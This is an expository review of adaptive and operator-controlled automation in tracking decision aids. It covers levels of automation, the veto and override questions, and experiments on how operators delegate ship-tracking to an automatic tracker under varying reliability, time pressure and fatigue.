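# Adaptive automation and human override in time-critical tracking decision aids

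## Tracking decision aids, their modes and who may change them

A tracking decision aid is a computer system that helps an operator follow moving objects, such as ships on a tactical display or aircraft on a radar screen, when there is little time to act. It usually has more than one mode, a setting that determines which parts of the work the machine does and which the operator does, or which method the machine uses. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about whether the operator should change the mode or the aid should change it based on its own measurements.

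*Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998) describes a task in which the operator's own ship sits at the centre of a round display and up to eight other vessels move around it. Every 40 seconds a new table of signals arrives, listing the bearing, distance and strength of each. The operator has to work out which signal belongs to which vessel, update that vessel's marker, and ignore the noise, which averages about six spurious signals per batch. In earlier trials, most trained people could update about eight vessels by hand in 40 seconds without noise, but only about six with it, roughly two fewer than a full display holds. The operator can assign any vessel to an automatic tracker, software that links each new signal to an existing vessel, and can take any vessel back.

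The software in that experiment never took over a vessel without being asked, but a designer could build software that did. It might count the vessels still waiting with ten seconds left and update them itself. That would complete some updates the operator was about to miss, but it would also rearrange the operator's work while they were doing it, in the busiest part of the cycle. As a compromise, the software could ask first, or announce the change and wait a few seconds for an objection. The designer's choice affects how well operators perform, how far they trust the aid, and how ready they are to take over when it gets something wrong.

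### Two tasks called tracking

Researchers use "tracking" for two different tasks. Tracking contacts means keeping the positions of several detected objects up to date on a display, as just described. Tracking with a cursor means using a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on a target. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) gave pilots a cursor-tracking task together with fuel management and system monitoring. The tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals, while the other two tasks stayed manual.

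Cursor tracking is popular because error is simply a distance on the screen, which a computer can log many times a second, and because an experimenter can hand the task to the machine and back without interrupting it. Jones (2014) ranks tracking tasks among the most accurate and flexible laboratory measures of sensory-motor control. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, laboratory comparisons of different ways to switch automation on usually combine cursor tracking with monitoring and resource management. Much of the evidence on who should switch modes therefore comes from experiments that include joystick tracking.

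That evidence may not apply to tracking contacts. An operator can see a cursor error at once and correct it with a hand movement, but an error with contacts can stay hidden. If the operator or the software attaches one ship's signal to another ship's track (a misassociation), the display still looks orderly, and the mistake can persist from one update to the next. McFadden and colleagues point out that an operator could make such an error and then assign the vessel to the automatic tracker, which would continue making it. An operator who resumes cursor tracking needs to see where the cursor is now, but one who resumes tracking a contact needs to know where it has been and which nearby signals might belong to something else.

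Under multiple resource theory, which Inagaki summarises, two tasks interfere with each other much more when they draw on the same mental resources than when they draw on different ones. An aid that holds a cursor steady frees the operator's hand and some of the attention that guided it, while an aid that sorts signals frees memory and judgement. Either could lower the total load, but which other tasks become easier depends on the aid.

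### How much the machine does

The usual measure is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A condensed version of Sheridan's simplified 1992 wording follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
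| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts it or not, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the operator approves | Gives or withholds consent |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Can veto before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects to | May or may not learn of it |
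| 10 | Acts alone | Has no part |

Most disputes about switching concern levels 5, 6 and 7. Under both consent (level 5) and veto (level 6), the machine announces what it plans to do and the operator can refuse. If the operator is too busy to answer, the machine goes ahead under veto but not under consent. From level 7 upwards, the machine notifies the operator only afterwards, if at all.

Inagaki places the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6. In his view, even a system that gives the operator a veto breaks the principle of human-centred automation, which requires the operator to keep final authority. That seems strict for a slow task but about right for a fast one. The scale does not specify how long the veto period lasts, and one second gives a busy operator very little time to respond. In the eight-vessel task, a ten-second veto period would take a quarter of every cycle.

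The scale has no separate level for override. An operator overrides the machine by cancelling or replacing an action it has already chosen or is already carrying out. For example, two systems at level 7 might both act first and report afterwards, but only one might let the operator reverse the action with a click.

The level of automation also depends on which task it describes. In the experiment by McFadden and colleagues, the software paired signals with the vessels assigned to it at roughly level 7, since it moved the marker and the operator saw the result. Choosing which vessels the software should handle was at level 1, because the operator did it without any help. A single level for the whole system would hide who made that choice, which matters most here.

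*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. For contacts on a display, acquisition covers collecting signals and perhaps filtering out weak ones. Analysis covers deciding which signal belongs to which ship and predicting where the ship will go. Choice covers deciding what to do about a ship that is closing fast, and action covers doing it. An automatic tracker works mainly at the analysis stage. The degree of automation is a combined measure of how many stages a system automates and how far it automates each one.

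A committee of the US National Research Council used the same division when it considered the future of civil air traffic control. Inagaki reports that the committee concluded that acquisition and analysis could and should be highly automatic, but that human controllers should go on making most of the decisions. The stages are convenient for stating such recommendations, but it is less certain that they predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how people behave in complex working systems, where the models' predictions often differ from real-life observations.

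### Who starts a change, and who can cancel it

Automation can be static, adaptable or adaptive, depending on how its share of the task changes. In static automation, the share stays the same during operation. In adaptable automation, the operator starts the change. In adaptive automation, the machine starts it in response to a trigger, which is a measurement or event such as a rise in the operator's heart rate or the arrival of a new threat.

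*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, describes the drawbacks of static, adaptable and adaptive automation. Static automation cannot adjust when something unexpected happens, and it raises the risk that pilots misuse it, stop using it or lose their own skills. Adaptable automation gives an overloaded pilot one more thing to do. Problems with adaptive automation tend to arise when a task passes between machine and pilot and the pilot does not know that control has moved or why.

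The boundaries between the three are less clear than their definitions suggest. Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static even though the pilot switches it on and off, because nothing in the system responds to the pilot's workload. Other researchers call the same autopilot adaptable, since the pilot can change its share of the flying at any time. The second usage is more helpful for tracking aids because it correctly classes the eight-vessel tracker, which the operator assigns and recalls vessel by vessel, as adaptable.

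"Adaptive" is also used loosely. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as ones that change their behaviour to suit their users' changing needs, "often without explicit instructions" from them, which leaves room for systems that wait for an instruction. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies comparing adaptive automation with static automation or manual work, and included experiments in which either the system or the user did the switching. The overall averages therefore bear on whether flexible automation works better than fixed automation, but on their own they cannot show who should do the switching.

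All of these labels describe who may start a change. Who may cancel one is a separate question, and people often confuse the two. Suppose the eight-vessel tracker automatically took over three ships whenever the operator fell behind, and the operator could take back any of them by clicking its marker. The aid would be adaptive because the machine started the change, and the operator would still have an override. If the designer removed the click, the aid would be just as adaptive, but the operator could no longer correct it.

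An override can also be partial. Inagaki mentions aircraft in which the pilot can add force to the controls when the autopilot's manoeuvre seems inadequate. The pilot and the autopilot then fly together for a while, which is called sharing control. In trading control, one of them has the whole task at any given time.

An operator who has the right to start a change is not always free to decide against it. Inagaki gives the example of a crew that has set up an automatic landing when the air traffic controller reports very strong winds and sends the aircraft to the opposite end of the runway. The approach from that end is over mountains and lacks the equipment for an automatic landing. The pilots then have to disconnect the autopilot under time pressure, when they would much rather keep it.

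The share of a task that the aid takes over can also vary. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, distinguish allocation, in which the aid takes over a whole task; partitioning, in which it takes over part of one; and transformation, in which it makes the task easier but leaves it to the operator. On a crowded contact display, allocation would mean that the aid updates a ship's track without the operator's help. Partitioning might mean that it proposes matches between signals and ships for the operator to confirm, and transformation might mean that it dims weak signals. A designer who worries about an aid taking over work unasked may be less concerned about dimming, because the operator still does the task.

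### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

Experiments on these aids nearly always report performance, such as the percentage of contacts that the operator and the software together keep up to date. Performance alone can mislead, because an operator may get good results while close to exhaustion or without knowing what the software is doing. Researchers therefore also try to measure the operator's state.

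Workload is the demand a task places on a person's mental capacity. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration after a session. The researcher combines the six ratings into one score, sometimes weighting them by how much each mattered to the participant. The method is inexpensive and sensitive, but the score mixes the difficulty of the work with participants' feelings about it. Johnson found that when a system takes over because performance has dropped, operators may worry about losing the task whenever they make mistakes, which can raise their frustration and effort ratings. A higher score after such a session therefore does not prove that the task itself became harder. Researchers can also record heart rate and pupil size continuously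 to compare with the questionnaire, although both respond to things other than workload.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers often measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the fastest contact is, which contacts the software is handling and which one will come too close first. Scoring is straightforward because the simulator holds the true answers. However, the freeze interrupts the work, the questions partly test memory, and the method cannot be used in a real ship's operations room, where work cannot be frozen. Some studies instead use indirect signs, such as whether the operator notices a critical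 event or recovers quickly after the automation fails.

Trust is the operator's attitude to the aid, and reliance is how much the operator uses it. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements about the system, for example that it is dependable. They measure reliance by how many contacts the operator assigns to the software, or how often the operator accepts its advice. They can also use eye-tracking equipment to record how long the operator looks at the automated task. A short looking time may mean high trust, but it may equally mean that another task has taken up all the operator's attention.

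Trust in automation and reliance on it tend to move together. McFadden and colleagues cite experiments from 1989 and 1992 in which people's use of automatic controllers varied with their trust in them. They also describe an experiment by Alex Kirlik in which the link is much harder to see. Participants flew a simulated helicopter, monitored four others and occasionally typed strings of commands. Kirlik expected them to engage the autopilot while they typed, but none did, partly because engaging it usually took longer than finishing a piece of the typing. A researcher who looked only at reliance might have concluded that these people distrusted the autopilot, when they may have been saving time.

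### Where adaptive aiding came from

The idea of adaptive automation dates from 1974 and a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The engineer William Rouse later wrote that the investigators began by worrying about "getting the technology to work" and paid less attention to how pilots would deal with it. Then, as Inagaki recounts, they came across situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Since neither choice was a mistake, a more capable computer would not necessarily have solved the problem, and somebody had to settle who was doing what.

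The standard guide to dividing work between people and machines was a list edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. It gave recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement as the strengths of people, and speed, repetition and doing many things at once as those of machines. Designers could give each job to whichever was better at it. But either could do many cockpit jobs acceptably, and a comparison made during design doesn't account for a pilot who is tired or busy with other tasks. Rouse and colleagues asked why a task should belong permanently to one performer. That question led naturally to the idea of varying the kind of help with the situation. In 1977 Rouse proposed moving tasks between the operator and the machine to keep the operator's workload near a suitable level from moment to moment.

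Fifteen years later, Andes and Rouse wrote that decision aids in general had mostly been unsuccessful, in that developers either never fielded them or fielded them and found that nobody used them. They blamed rigid design, particularly the habit of computerising everything possible and leaving people the remainder. Their framework for adaptive aids consists of six questions: what the aid adapts to, who does the adapting, when it happens, which methods apply, how the aid carries them out, and what information the operator and the aid exchange.

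They then tested how experienced designers would answer. Three people working alone and one team of two, which included a former Air Force pilot, specified aids for 42 events in a fighter mission. Each designer was highly consistent from event to event, but the answers varied a good deal between designers, as did the information they relied on. Four sets of answers are too few to say much about the profession, but the designers had an average of seven years' experience of adaptive aiding and all worked from the same scenario.

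*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US nuclear regulator, lists problems that adaptive automation might relieve in highly automated plants: operators lose situation awareness, grow complacent and let their manual skills decline. An aid that returns work to operators in quiet periods and takes it over in busy ones should help with all of these, provided that a person or a system switches it at the right time.

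### The case for each side

In 1988, Rouse made the main argument for letting the machine switch modes. Operators need help most when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it, and someone with enough time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the job with little or no help. In the eight-vessel task, assigning ships to the software takes time away from updating them.

One argument for leaving the choice to the operator is that aids fail. Sensors break, programs contain errors and data can be wrong. Inagaki observes that if a fallible system is allowed to reassign work by itself, the operator may have to watch it constantly, which adds a new task to the existing ones. Operators are also there to deal with events that the designers did not foresee, which a trigger is least likely to cover. Johnson warns that when an aid changes mode unexpectedly, the operator may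 fail to take over when necessary, believing that the machine is still doing the task.

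## How operators use an automatic tracker when the choice is theirs

Letting operators choose the mode is easier to justify if they choose well. The eight-vessel task is a fair test of this because participants could use the tracker as much or as little as they liked. Using it well requires knowing which vessels it can follow, which depends on how the software matches signals to vessels.

### How the tracker matches a signal to a vessel

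When a new table of signals arrives, the tracker that McFadden and colleagues built goes through the same steps for each vessel assigned to it:

1. It searches an ellipse centred on the vessel's last marked position and ignores every signal outside.
2. It scores each signal inside the ellipse by its distance from the marker, so that nearer signals score higher.
3. It takes the best-scoring signal and, if the score exceeds a set minimum (the association threshold), moves the marker there.

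If no signal passes, the marker stays where it was, with an X on it, and the unmatched signals appear in the operator's own table. The experimenter sets the size of the ellipse and the threshold, and can require a higher score for weak signals, which are more likely to be noise.

Changing either setting reduces one kind of error but increases another. With a small search ellipse, the tracker loses vessels that move fast, zigzag or circle, because their next signal falls outside it. A large ellipse catches those vessels but also lets in noise and signals from other ships. Raising the threshold makes each match more likely to be right but leaves more vessels unmatched. McFadden and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfect tracker of this kind, and that the sensible aim is one that does better with an operator than either would alone.

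Two vessels passing each other show why. Suppose they move along a line, and between two updates vessel A goes from 2 to 3.5 while vessel B goes from 4 to 2.5. The tracker compares the old markers with the new signals:

| | Signal at 2.5 (from B) | Signal at 3.5 (from A) |
|---|---|---|
| A's marker, at 2 | 0.5 away | 1.5 away |
| B's marker, at 4 | 1.5 away | 0.5 away |

Each marker is nearer to the other vessel's signal, so the tracker swaps them. No search distance lets it track both vessels correctly. Below 0.5 it finds no signal and loses both, and at any greater distance it swaps the markers.

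The swap can also last. If both vessels hold their course, A's next signal comes from 5 and B's from 1. A's marker, now at 2.5, is 1.5 from B's signal and 2.5 from A's, so a tracker that searches far enough keeps following the wrong ship. A's marker has then moved from 2 to 2.5 and back to 1, as if the ship had reversed. In the experiments, the display drew a line through each marker's last five positions, and a swap often appeared as a kink in that line. In the first experiment, a window showing recent scores for the operator and the tracker could also reveal it. An operator who knew that A had been moving steadily to the right could have used that heading, which the matching rule does not use, to avoid the mistake. A rule that included heading would handle this case but fail when a ship turned.

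A lost vessel is easy to spot because its marker carries an X and its signal is listed in the operator's table. When a misassociation swaps two vessels' signals, both markers still have a signal and neither signal is left in the table. Operators can therefore repair losses as they occur, but they can repair a misassociation only if they look for it.

### Eight vessels and three grades of tracker

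In their first experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained eight people, five of them military personnel, over at least four sessions. Each then completed fifteen runs in which the display built up to eight vessels, mostly with a new table every 40 seconds. The experimenters changed the size of the ellipse between runs to give the tracker low, moderate or high reliability. In a baseline condition, the ellipse was so small that the tracker could follow only a stationary vessel. Participants knew that the tracker might be very good or useless, but not which version they had.

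| Tracker | Vessels it would track correctly if assigned all eight | Vessels tracked by operator and tracker together | The same, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | – | 66% | 5.3 |
| Low reliability | 53% | 80% | 6.4 |
| Moderate reliability | 70% | 89% | 7.1 |
| High reliability | 78% | 92% | 7.4 |

Even a tracker that failed almost half the time gained operators about one extra vessel per update. The further gain from moderate to high reliability was not statistically significant. At every level of reliability, the operator and tracker together did better than either alone, as intended.

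More time helped much less. In a further condition without a working tracker, participants had 50 seconds per update instead of 40, but they handled only 0.3 more vessels and mistook more noise for ships. McFadden and colleagues suggest that people dealt with the clear signals first, so they spent the extra seconds on faint ones that were hard to tell from noise. The vessels also moved further in the longer interval, which made them harder to match.

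The reliability figures count a vessel as tracked only if the tracker is following the right one. Counting swapped vessels too raises the figures to 55, 76 and 85%. The gap grows from 2 to 7 percentage points as the ellipse gets larger, as the example on the line would suggest. To an operator glancing at the display, the tracker's reliability looks closer to the higher figures, so the operator may overestimate it.

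On average, participants assigned the tracker about as many vessels as it could handle, but hardly any individual did so. Four people used the tracker less than its reliability justified. They began each run by assigning it nearly every vessel, then withdrew vessels as the run went on. Another four used it more than its reliability justified, repeatedly reassigning vessels that it had dropped and could not follow consistently. Only one person showed the pattern that McFadden and colleagues had predicted, using the worst tracker too little and the best one too much.

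"Over-use" of the tracker only slightly reduced the number of vessels these operators tracked. When the tracker lost a vessel, the operator could still update that vessel by hand before the next table arrived, without any penalty for the tracker's failure. The heaviest users were also the people who needed the tracker most. In the baseline condition, the light users had managed about 20% more vessels than the heavy users, but with a working tracker the two groups did about equally well.

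The difference appeared in misassociations. In one of the three scenarios, several pairs of vessels passed close to each other. The table gives the percentage of vessels matched to the wrong signal in that scenario, broken down by who made the match.

| Tracker | Heavy users: by hand | Heavy users: by tracker | Light users: by hand | Light users: by tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 2.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
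| Low reliability | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate reliability | 1.6 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| High reliability | 0.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

When the two sources are added together, the heavy users' share of vessels wrong rose from 2.9% without a tracker to 11.5% with the best one, while the light users' share fell from 6.0% to 3.1%. With only four people in each group, the difference in misassociations between the groups was not statistically significant. This scenario was also the worst of the three, and some of the tracker's errors may have started as the operator's own.

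Lack of time does not explain why the heavy users missed these errors. Without a working tracker, participants took their last action an average of 35 seconds into the 40-second cycle. With the most reliable tracker, they finished before 20 seconds, which left half the cycle for checking trails. Studies of many kinds of automation commonly find that people fail to watch a machine that seems dependable.

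Participants could also have used the tracker to filter out noise, but the rate of false alarms suggests that few did. Noise signals last only one or two updates and appear at random positions. With a few clicks, an operator unsure about a faint signal could have added it to the display, assigned it to the tracker and deleted it if the tracker failed to find it again.

### When the tracker gets worse

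In the first experiment, participants may have had no real choice about using the tracker, because eight vessels were more than anyone could handle by hand. They also started every run without knowing how good the tracker was. For the second experiment, McFadden and colleagues recruited twenty people and gave half of them six vessels and the other half eight. Each person spent two sessions with a tracker that was 89% reliable and two with one that was 60% reliable, and half the participants had the better one first. Participants received no feedback during the test sessions.

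McFadden and colleagues expected people to use the tracker less when it got worse, especially with only six vessels. But seventeen of the twenty kept their use roughly steady. Two who started with the better version cut their use by half or more when it got worse, and one who started with the worse version raised it by 30% when it improved. Five of the ten people with six vessels used the tracker as much as they could, whatever its reliability.

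The averages are a little less conclusive, because mean use was lower with the worse tracker in all four groups, by 2 to 14 percentage points, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect. But any drop here was smaller than the clear drops found in earlier experiments, in which people practised with a reliable controller that then deteriorated without warning.

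One reason may be the way the tracker failed. In the first experiment it failed because its ellipse was small, and a small ellipse tends to lose the same fast or turning vessels repeatedly. An operator can learn which vessels those are and track them manually. In the second experiment the ellipse stayed large and the threshold rose, so the tracker might drop a vessel on one update and follow it on the next. Participants had less of a pattern to learn, and most kept using the tracker as before. How people can use an aid therefore depends more on whether its failures are predictable than on its percentage reliability.

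With eight vessels, people who used the tracker more also tracked more vessels, but this does not show that heavy use is the better strategy. People who were slow at the task may have had no time to reassign the vessels that the tracker dropped, which would lower both their use and their score.

These results raise the question of whether trackers are a special case. In a later experiment, reported in *Factors affecting performance on target monitoring task employing an automatic tracker*, McFadden, Vimalachandran and Blackmore (2004) examined how closely performance with a tracker resembles performance with better-studied kinds of automation.

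### Trust against self-confidence

People who know that an aid is poor may still have good reason to use it. In 1992 Lee and Moray reported an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control it by hand or automatically. Lee and Moray followed how participants' trust in the automatic controllers changed over time and examined what participants did when faults occurred. Trust alone did not account for the participants' choices, so Lee and Moray proposed that the choice also depends on self-confidence, meaning the operator's belief in their own ability to do the job by hand. In the simplest form of this proposal, an operator hands over control when trust exceeds self-confidence and keeps it otherwise.

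This fits the tracker experiments fairly well. The participants who did best without the tracker used it least. In the second experiment, cautious use appeared mainly among people who had only six vessels and had started with the worse tracker. These people had the most reason to rely on themselves. McFadden and colleagues inferred trust and self-confidence from behaviour rather than measuring them with a questionnaire.

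Even a tracker that deserves little trust can be useful when an operator can hand over part of a task. If the operator can update five vessels, the tracker only has to be better than nothing for the sixth, seventh and eighth. As a rough calculation, suppose that operators kept updating by hand the 66% of vessels they managed without help, and gave the tracker the other 34%. Trackers with reliabilities of 53, 70 and 78% would raise the total to 84, 90 and 93%. The participants actually reached 80, 89 and 92%, but they did not divide the work in this way, so the close match is partly luck.

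McFadden and colleagues also suggest that participants used the tracker heavily because they never gave up control. Participants could check and correct any match, and responsibility for a lost vessel returned to them. People may be more willing to delegate when they can undo it. McFadden and colleagues admit that they have little direct evidence for this, and testing it would require a version of the task in which participants could not take vessels back.

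*Comparison of Performance on a Simulated Target Tracking Task*, by McFadden and McManus, compared the original system with one that could also detect new vessels and add them to the display, but that no longer let users track some vessels manually. The new system made the user more of a monitor, but it also reduced the number of actions needed to deal with the software's errors. Hit rate and response time did not differ between the systems. When the new system added vessels automatically, users missed fewer vessels but had more false alarms. Removing the option of manual tracking therefore did no obvious harm to overall performance, although the experiment did not measure which system users would have chosen.

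### What it costs to hand a task over

An operator who trusts an aid and doubts their own ability may still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analysed the helicopter simulation in which nobody engaged the autopilot to free themselves for typing. Engaging it took 5 to 10 seconds, because the pilot had to place a marker on a map and press a button. Most typing sessions lasted 5 to 15 seconds. The autopilot also flew at no more than three quarters of the top manual speed and used more fuel.

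Two of the five one-person crews used the autopilot almost all the time, and one flew by hand almost all the time. The other two switched back and forth, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times. To find out whether this was foolish, Kirlik built a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that finds the best action in each state of a system that moves between states at random. Its four states were the two control modes, each with and without a need to type.

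In a simple calculation from his figures, the helicopter earns 1 point for every second the autopilot flies it and 1.4 points for every second a skilled pilot does. Typing takes 10 seconds, and the gaps between typing sessions last 40 seconds. If the autopilot is off during typing, the helicopter coasts to a stop and earns nothing.

- If the pilot always flies by hand, each cycle earns 40 × 1.4 = 56 points in 50 seconds, or 1.12 points a second.
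- If the pilot engages the autopilot before typing, the helicopter earns 10 more points, making 66. But the cycle now also includes 8 seconds to engage the autopilot and 1 second to disengage it, during which the helicopter earns nothing. That gives 66 points in 59 seconds, just under 1.12 points a second.

So the pilot does two extra jobs in every cycle and ends up very slightly worse off. If engaging the autopilot took only 1 second, the cycle would last 52 seconds, the pilot would earn 1.27 points a second, and switching would be well worth it.

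Delay can make switching much less worthwhile. Some of the typing was urgent because a slow response could lose one of the other helicopters for the rest of the mission. If the penalty is 5 points per second of delay, 8 seconds spent on the autopilot subtract 40 points, and switching earns only 0.44 points a second. Kirlik found that, at that penalty, switching for each typing session was the best policy only if the autopilot took a second or less to engage. Otherwise, the best policy was to stay in one mode, which three of his five crews roughly did.

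Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay exactly, and his model shows what a well-adapted pilot should do, which real pilots don't always follow. Still, a designer can use such a model to estimate how quickly an aid must start to be worth using.

The same reasoning explains why people kept using a tracker that failed 40% of the time. Assigning a vessel takes two clicks, and the tracker then follows it until the operator takes it back. If the tracker succeeds on 60% of updates, independently each time, one assignment yields an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 successful updates before the first failure. Operators working by hand among noise needed nearly 7 seconds per vessel, so an assignment saves about 10 seconds of manual work for a few seconds of clicking. At 89% reliability, it yields about eight updates and saves nearly a minute. The tracker was often wrong, but it took much less effort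 per use than the well-engineered autopilot in Kirlik's simulation.

The automatic tracker took more work to use as it got worse, because after a failure the operator had to take the vessel back, match it by hand and assign it again. In the second experiment, participants made their last action between 11 and 16 seconds into the cycle with the better tracker, and between 25 and 29 seconds with the worse one.

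Learning to use an aid also takes effort, which is harder to spare under time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions, either by hand or with a tool that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one condition, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. Among the 16 participants whose data they analysed, this roughly doubled the odds of using the tool. Yet several said afterwards that they should have used it after the change but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it from the start because they felt an imperfect tool was not worth the effort of learning. The participant who did best under pressure considered the tool good enough, let it make a plan and then changed a pair of missiles.

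Some participants forgot the tool, which gives a little support to Rouse's argument that people have the least attention to spare for arranging help when they need it most. But these participants were mostly students with about an hour's experience of the task, and trained planners might well remember the tool.

People also misjudge when help is worth waiting for. *To Use or Not to Use*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, describes an online experiment in which researchers varied the delay of generative AI tools used by 508 people. Participants sometimes gave up on useful help too early and sometimes waited for it too long. Kirlik's crews may have been acting sensibly, but a designer cannot count on operators to find the best policy by themselves.

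### Keeping something to do

Some people keep part of a task even when the aid is perfect and takes almost no effort to use. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) asked participants to follow moving objects on a screen by eye, which is closer to tracking contacts than to tracking with a cursor. Nineteen identical circles, six of them targets, moved for 11 seconds while participants kept track of the targets they had chosen to follow. They gained a point for each target they identified and lost one for each wrong selection. They first worked alone, and later with an algorithm that tracked every target they did not choose and never made a mistake.

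The algorithm was flawless, so the best policy was to give it all six targets. The 26 participants in the first experiment did not know it was flawless. They tracked an average of 3.42 targets when working alone and still kept 2.68 for themselves when they had the algorithm. Another 26 participants in a second experiment knew it was flawless and behaved in much the same way.

In *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (2024), Wahn and Schmitz tested two explanations for why people keep some targets for themselves when an algorithm could track them all. Participants might not want to sit idle, or they might feel they ought to do the work they were paid for. Distrust and a high opinion of their own tracking do not easily explain the behavior. In the experiment, anyone who handed over all six targets could solve a mental rotation puzzle for extra pay.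 Participants handed over the whole task in 51% of trials, or 82% if they knew that the algorithm was flawless. Among those who knew, the figure was 57% when the puzzle carried no extra pay. Many participants mentioned avoiding boredom as a reason.

Having another task to do explained 28% of the variation in how much people handed over to the algorithm, compared with 8% for knowing how good the algorithm was. The participants were students with nothing serious at stake, and an operator in a ship's operations room usually has plenty of other work. But in quiet periods, operators may keep tasks for themselves just to stay occupied. That could be wasteful at the time but useful later if it keeps them in practice.

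### Differences between people, training and fatigue

In the second tracker experiment, results varied more between individuals than between conditions, and some of that variation may come from how people manage their attention. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift between tasks. They picked 18 low scorers and 18 high scorers for an experiment in which participants had to tell short signals from slightly longer ones. The signals were either lines on a screen or tones in headphones, and a machine that was right 90% of the time was available to help.

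Participants could switch among four modes at any time. They could work alone, answer first and then get the machine's answer, let the machine answer and veto it within three seconds, or use a mixture, which almost nobody liked. Participants with low attentional control scores spent significantly more time in the veto mode than working alone. High scorers worked alone more often than low scorers did. But the overall test for a link between attentional control and choice of mode was not significant, so this tendency is not a rule for assigning people to modes.

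In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues gave 32 other students a fixed arrangement, either the second opinion or the veto. These students generally performed better than those who had chosen for themselves. On a standard measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, where zero means guessing, the average for tones was 2.84 with a fixed arrangement and 2.16 with a free choice. For lines, the averages were 1.37 and 1.14. Thropp and colleagues suggest that choosing took up attention, that people did not notice when they needed more help, or that they preferred an arrangement that did not suit them best. They conclude that the amount of control operators want may differ from the amount they need.

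The comparison is weaker than it looks because different people took part in the two experiments. The free-choice averages also include answers participants gave before seeing the machine's, while the fixed averages include only answers given with its help. When people with a free choice did both tasks at once, they scored 1.25 for lines with the machine's help, which is closer to 1.37.

Vetoes may not have helped much either. A participant who accepted every answer from a machine that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of signal would score about 2.56 on the same measure. People in the fixed veto arrangement averaged 2.27, which suggests that they overruled the machine slightly too often or at the wrong moments. Overriding the machine helps only to the extent that operators can tell when it is wrong, and these signals were hard to judge.

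Training might improve how people choose. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had participants gather evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. In the first part of the experiment, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often, so that they would experience good practice. When they could then decide for themselves, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without it.

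Operators who were free to choose therefore used the aid less than the training had required, but they kept some of the benefit. The comparison with unaided trials cannot separate the effect of the early training from that of simply having an aid. A short period of required use is at least easy to try for a designer who wants to leave the choice to operators, and it would also introduce the tool to people like Boussemart's participants who never got to know it.

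Operators who use automation well at first may not keep doing so through a long watch. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. In a simulation, the participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for threatening objects. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also rated their confidence in every detection.

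With the software's help, participants found 79% of the main targets when they were rested, 80.5% after midnight and 78% the next morning. Their use of the cues also changed little across the aided sessions, as they rejected 17 to 22% of the correct cues and accepted 21 to 27% of the false ones. But by the last session their confidence had become a poorer guide to whether they were right, mainly because they felt surer about their false alarms. They also trusted the software less, although it worked exactly as before.

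The study doesn't show whether the software kept tired people from missing targets, because everyone did their only session without it while rested. Rested people detected targets equally well with and without the software, and tired people might have too.

The change in confidence is more relevant to delegation. Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose by weighing their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves. After a night without sleep, Smith and colleagues' participants had changed in both trust and self-confidence, but not in performance. They could only accept or reject cues, so the experiment does not show whether they would also have made worse decisions about when to switch the software on.

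## How an aid assesses which mode is best

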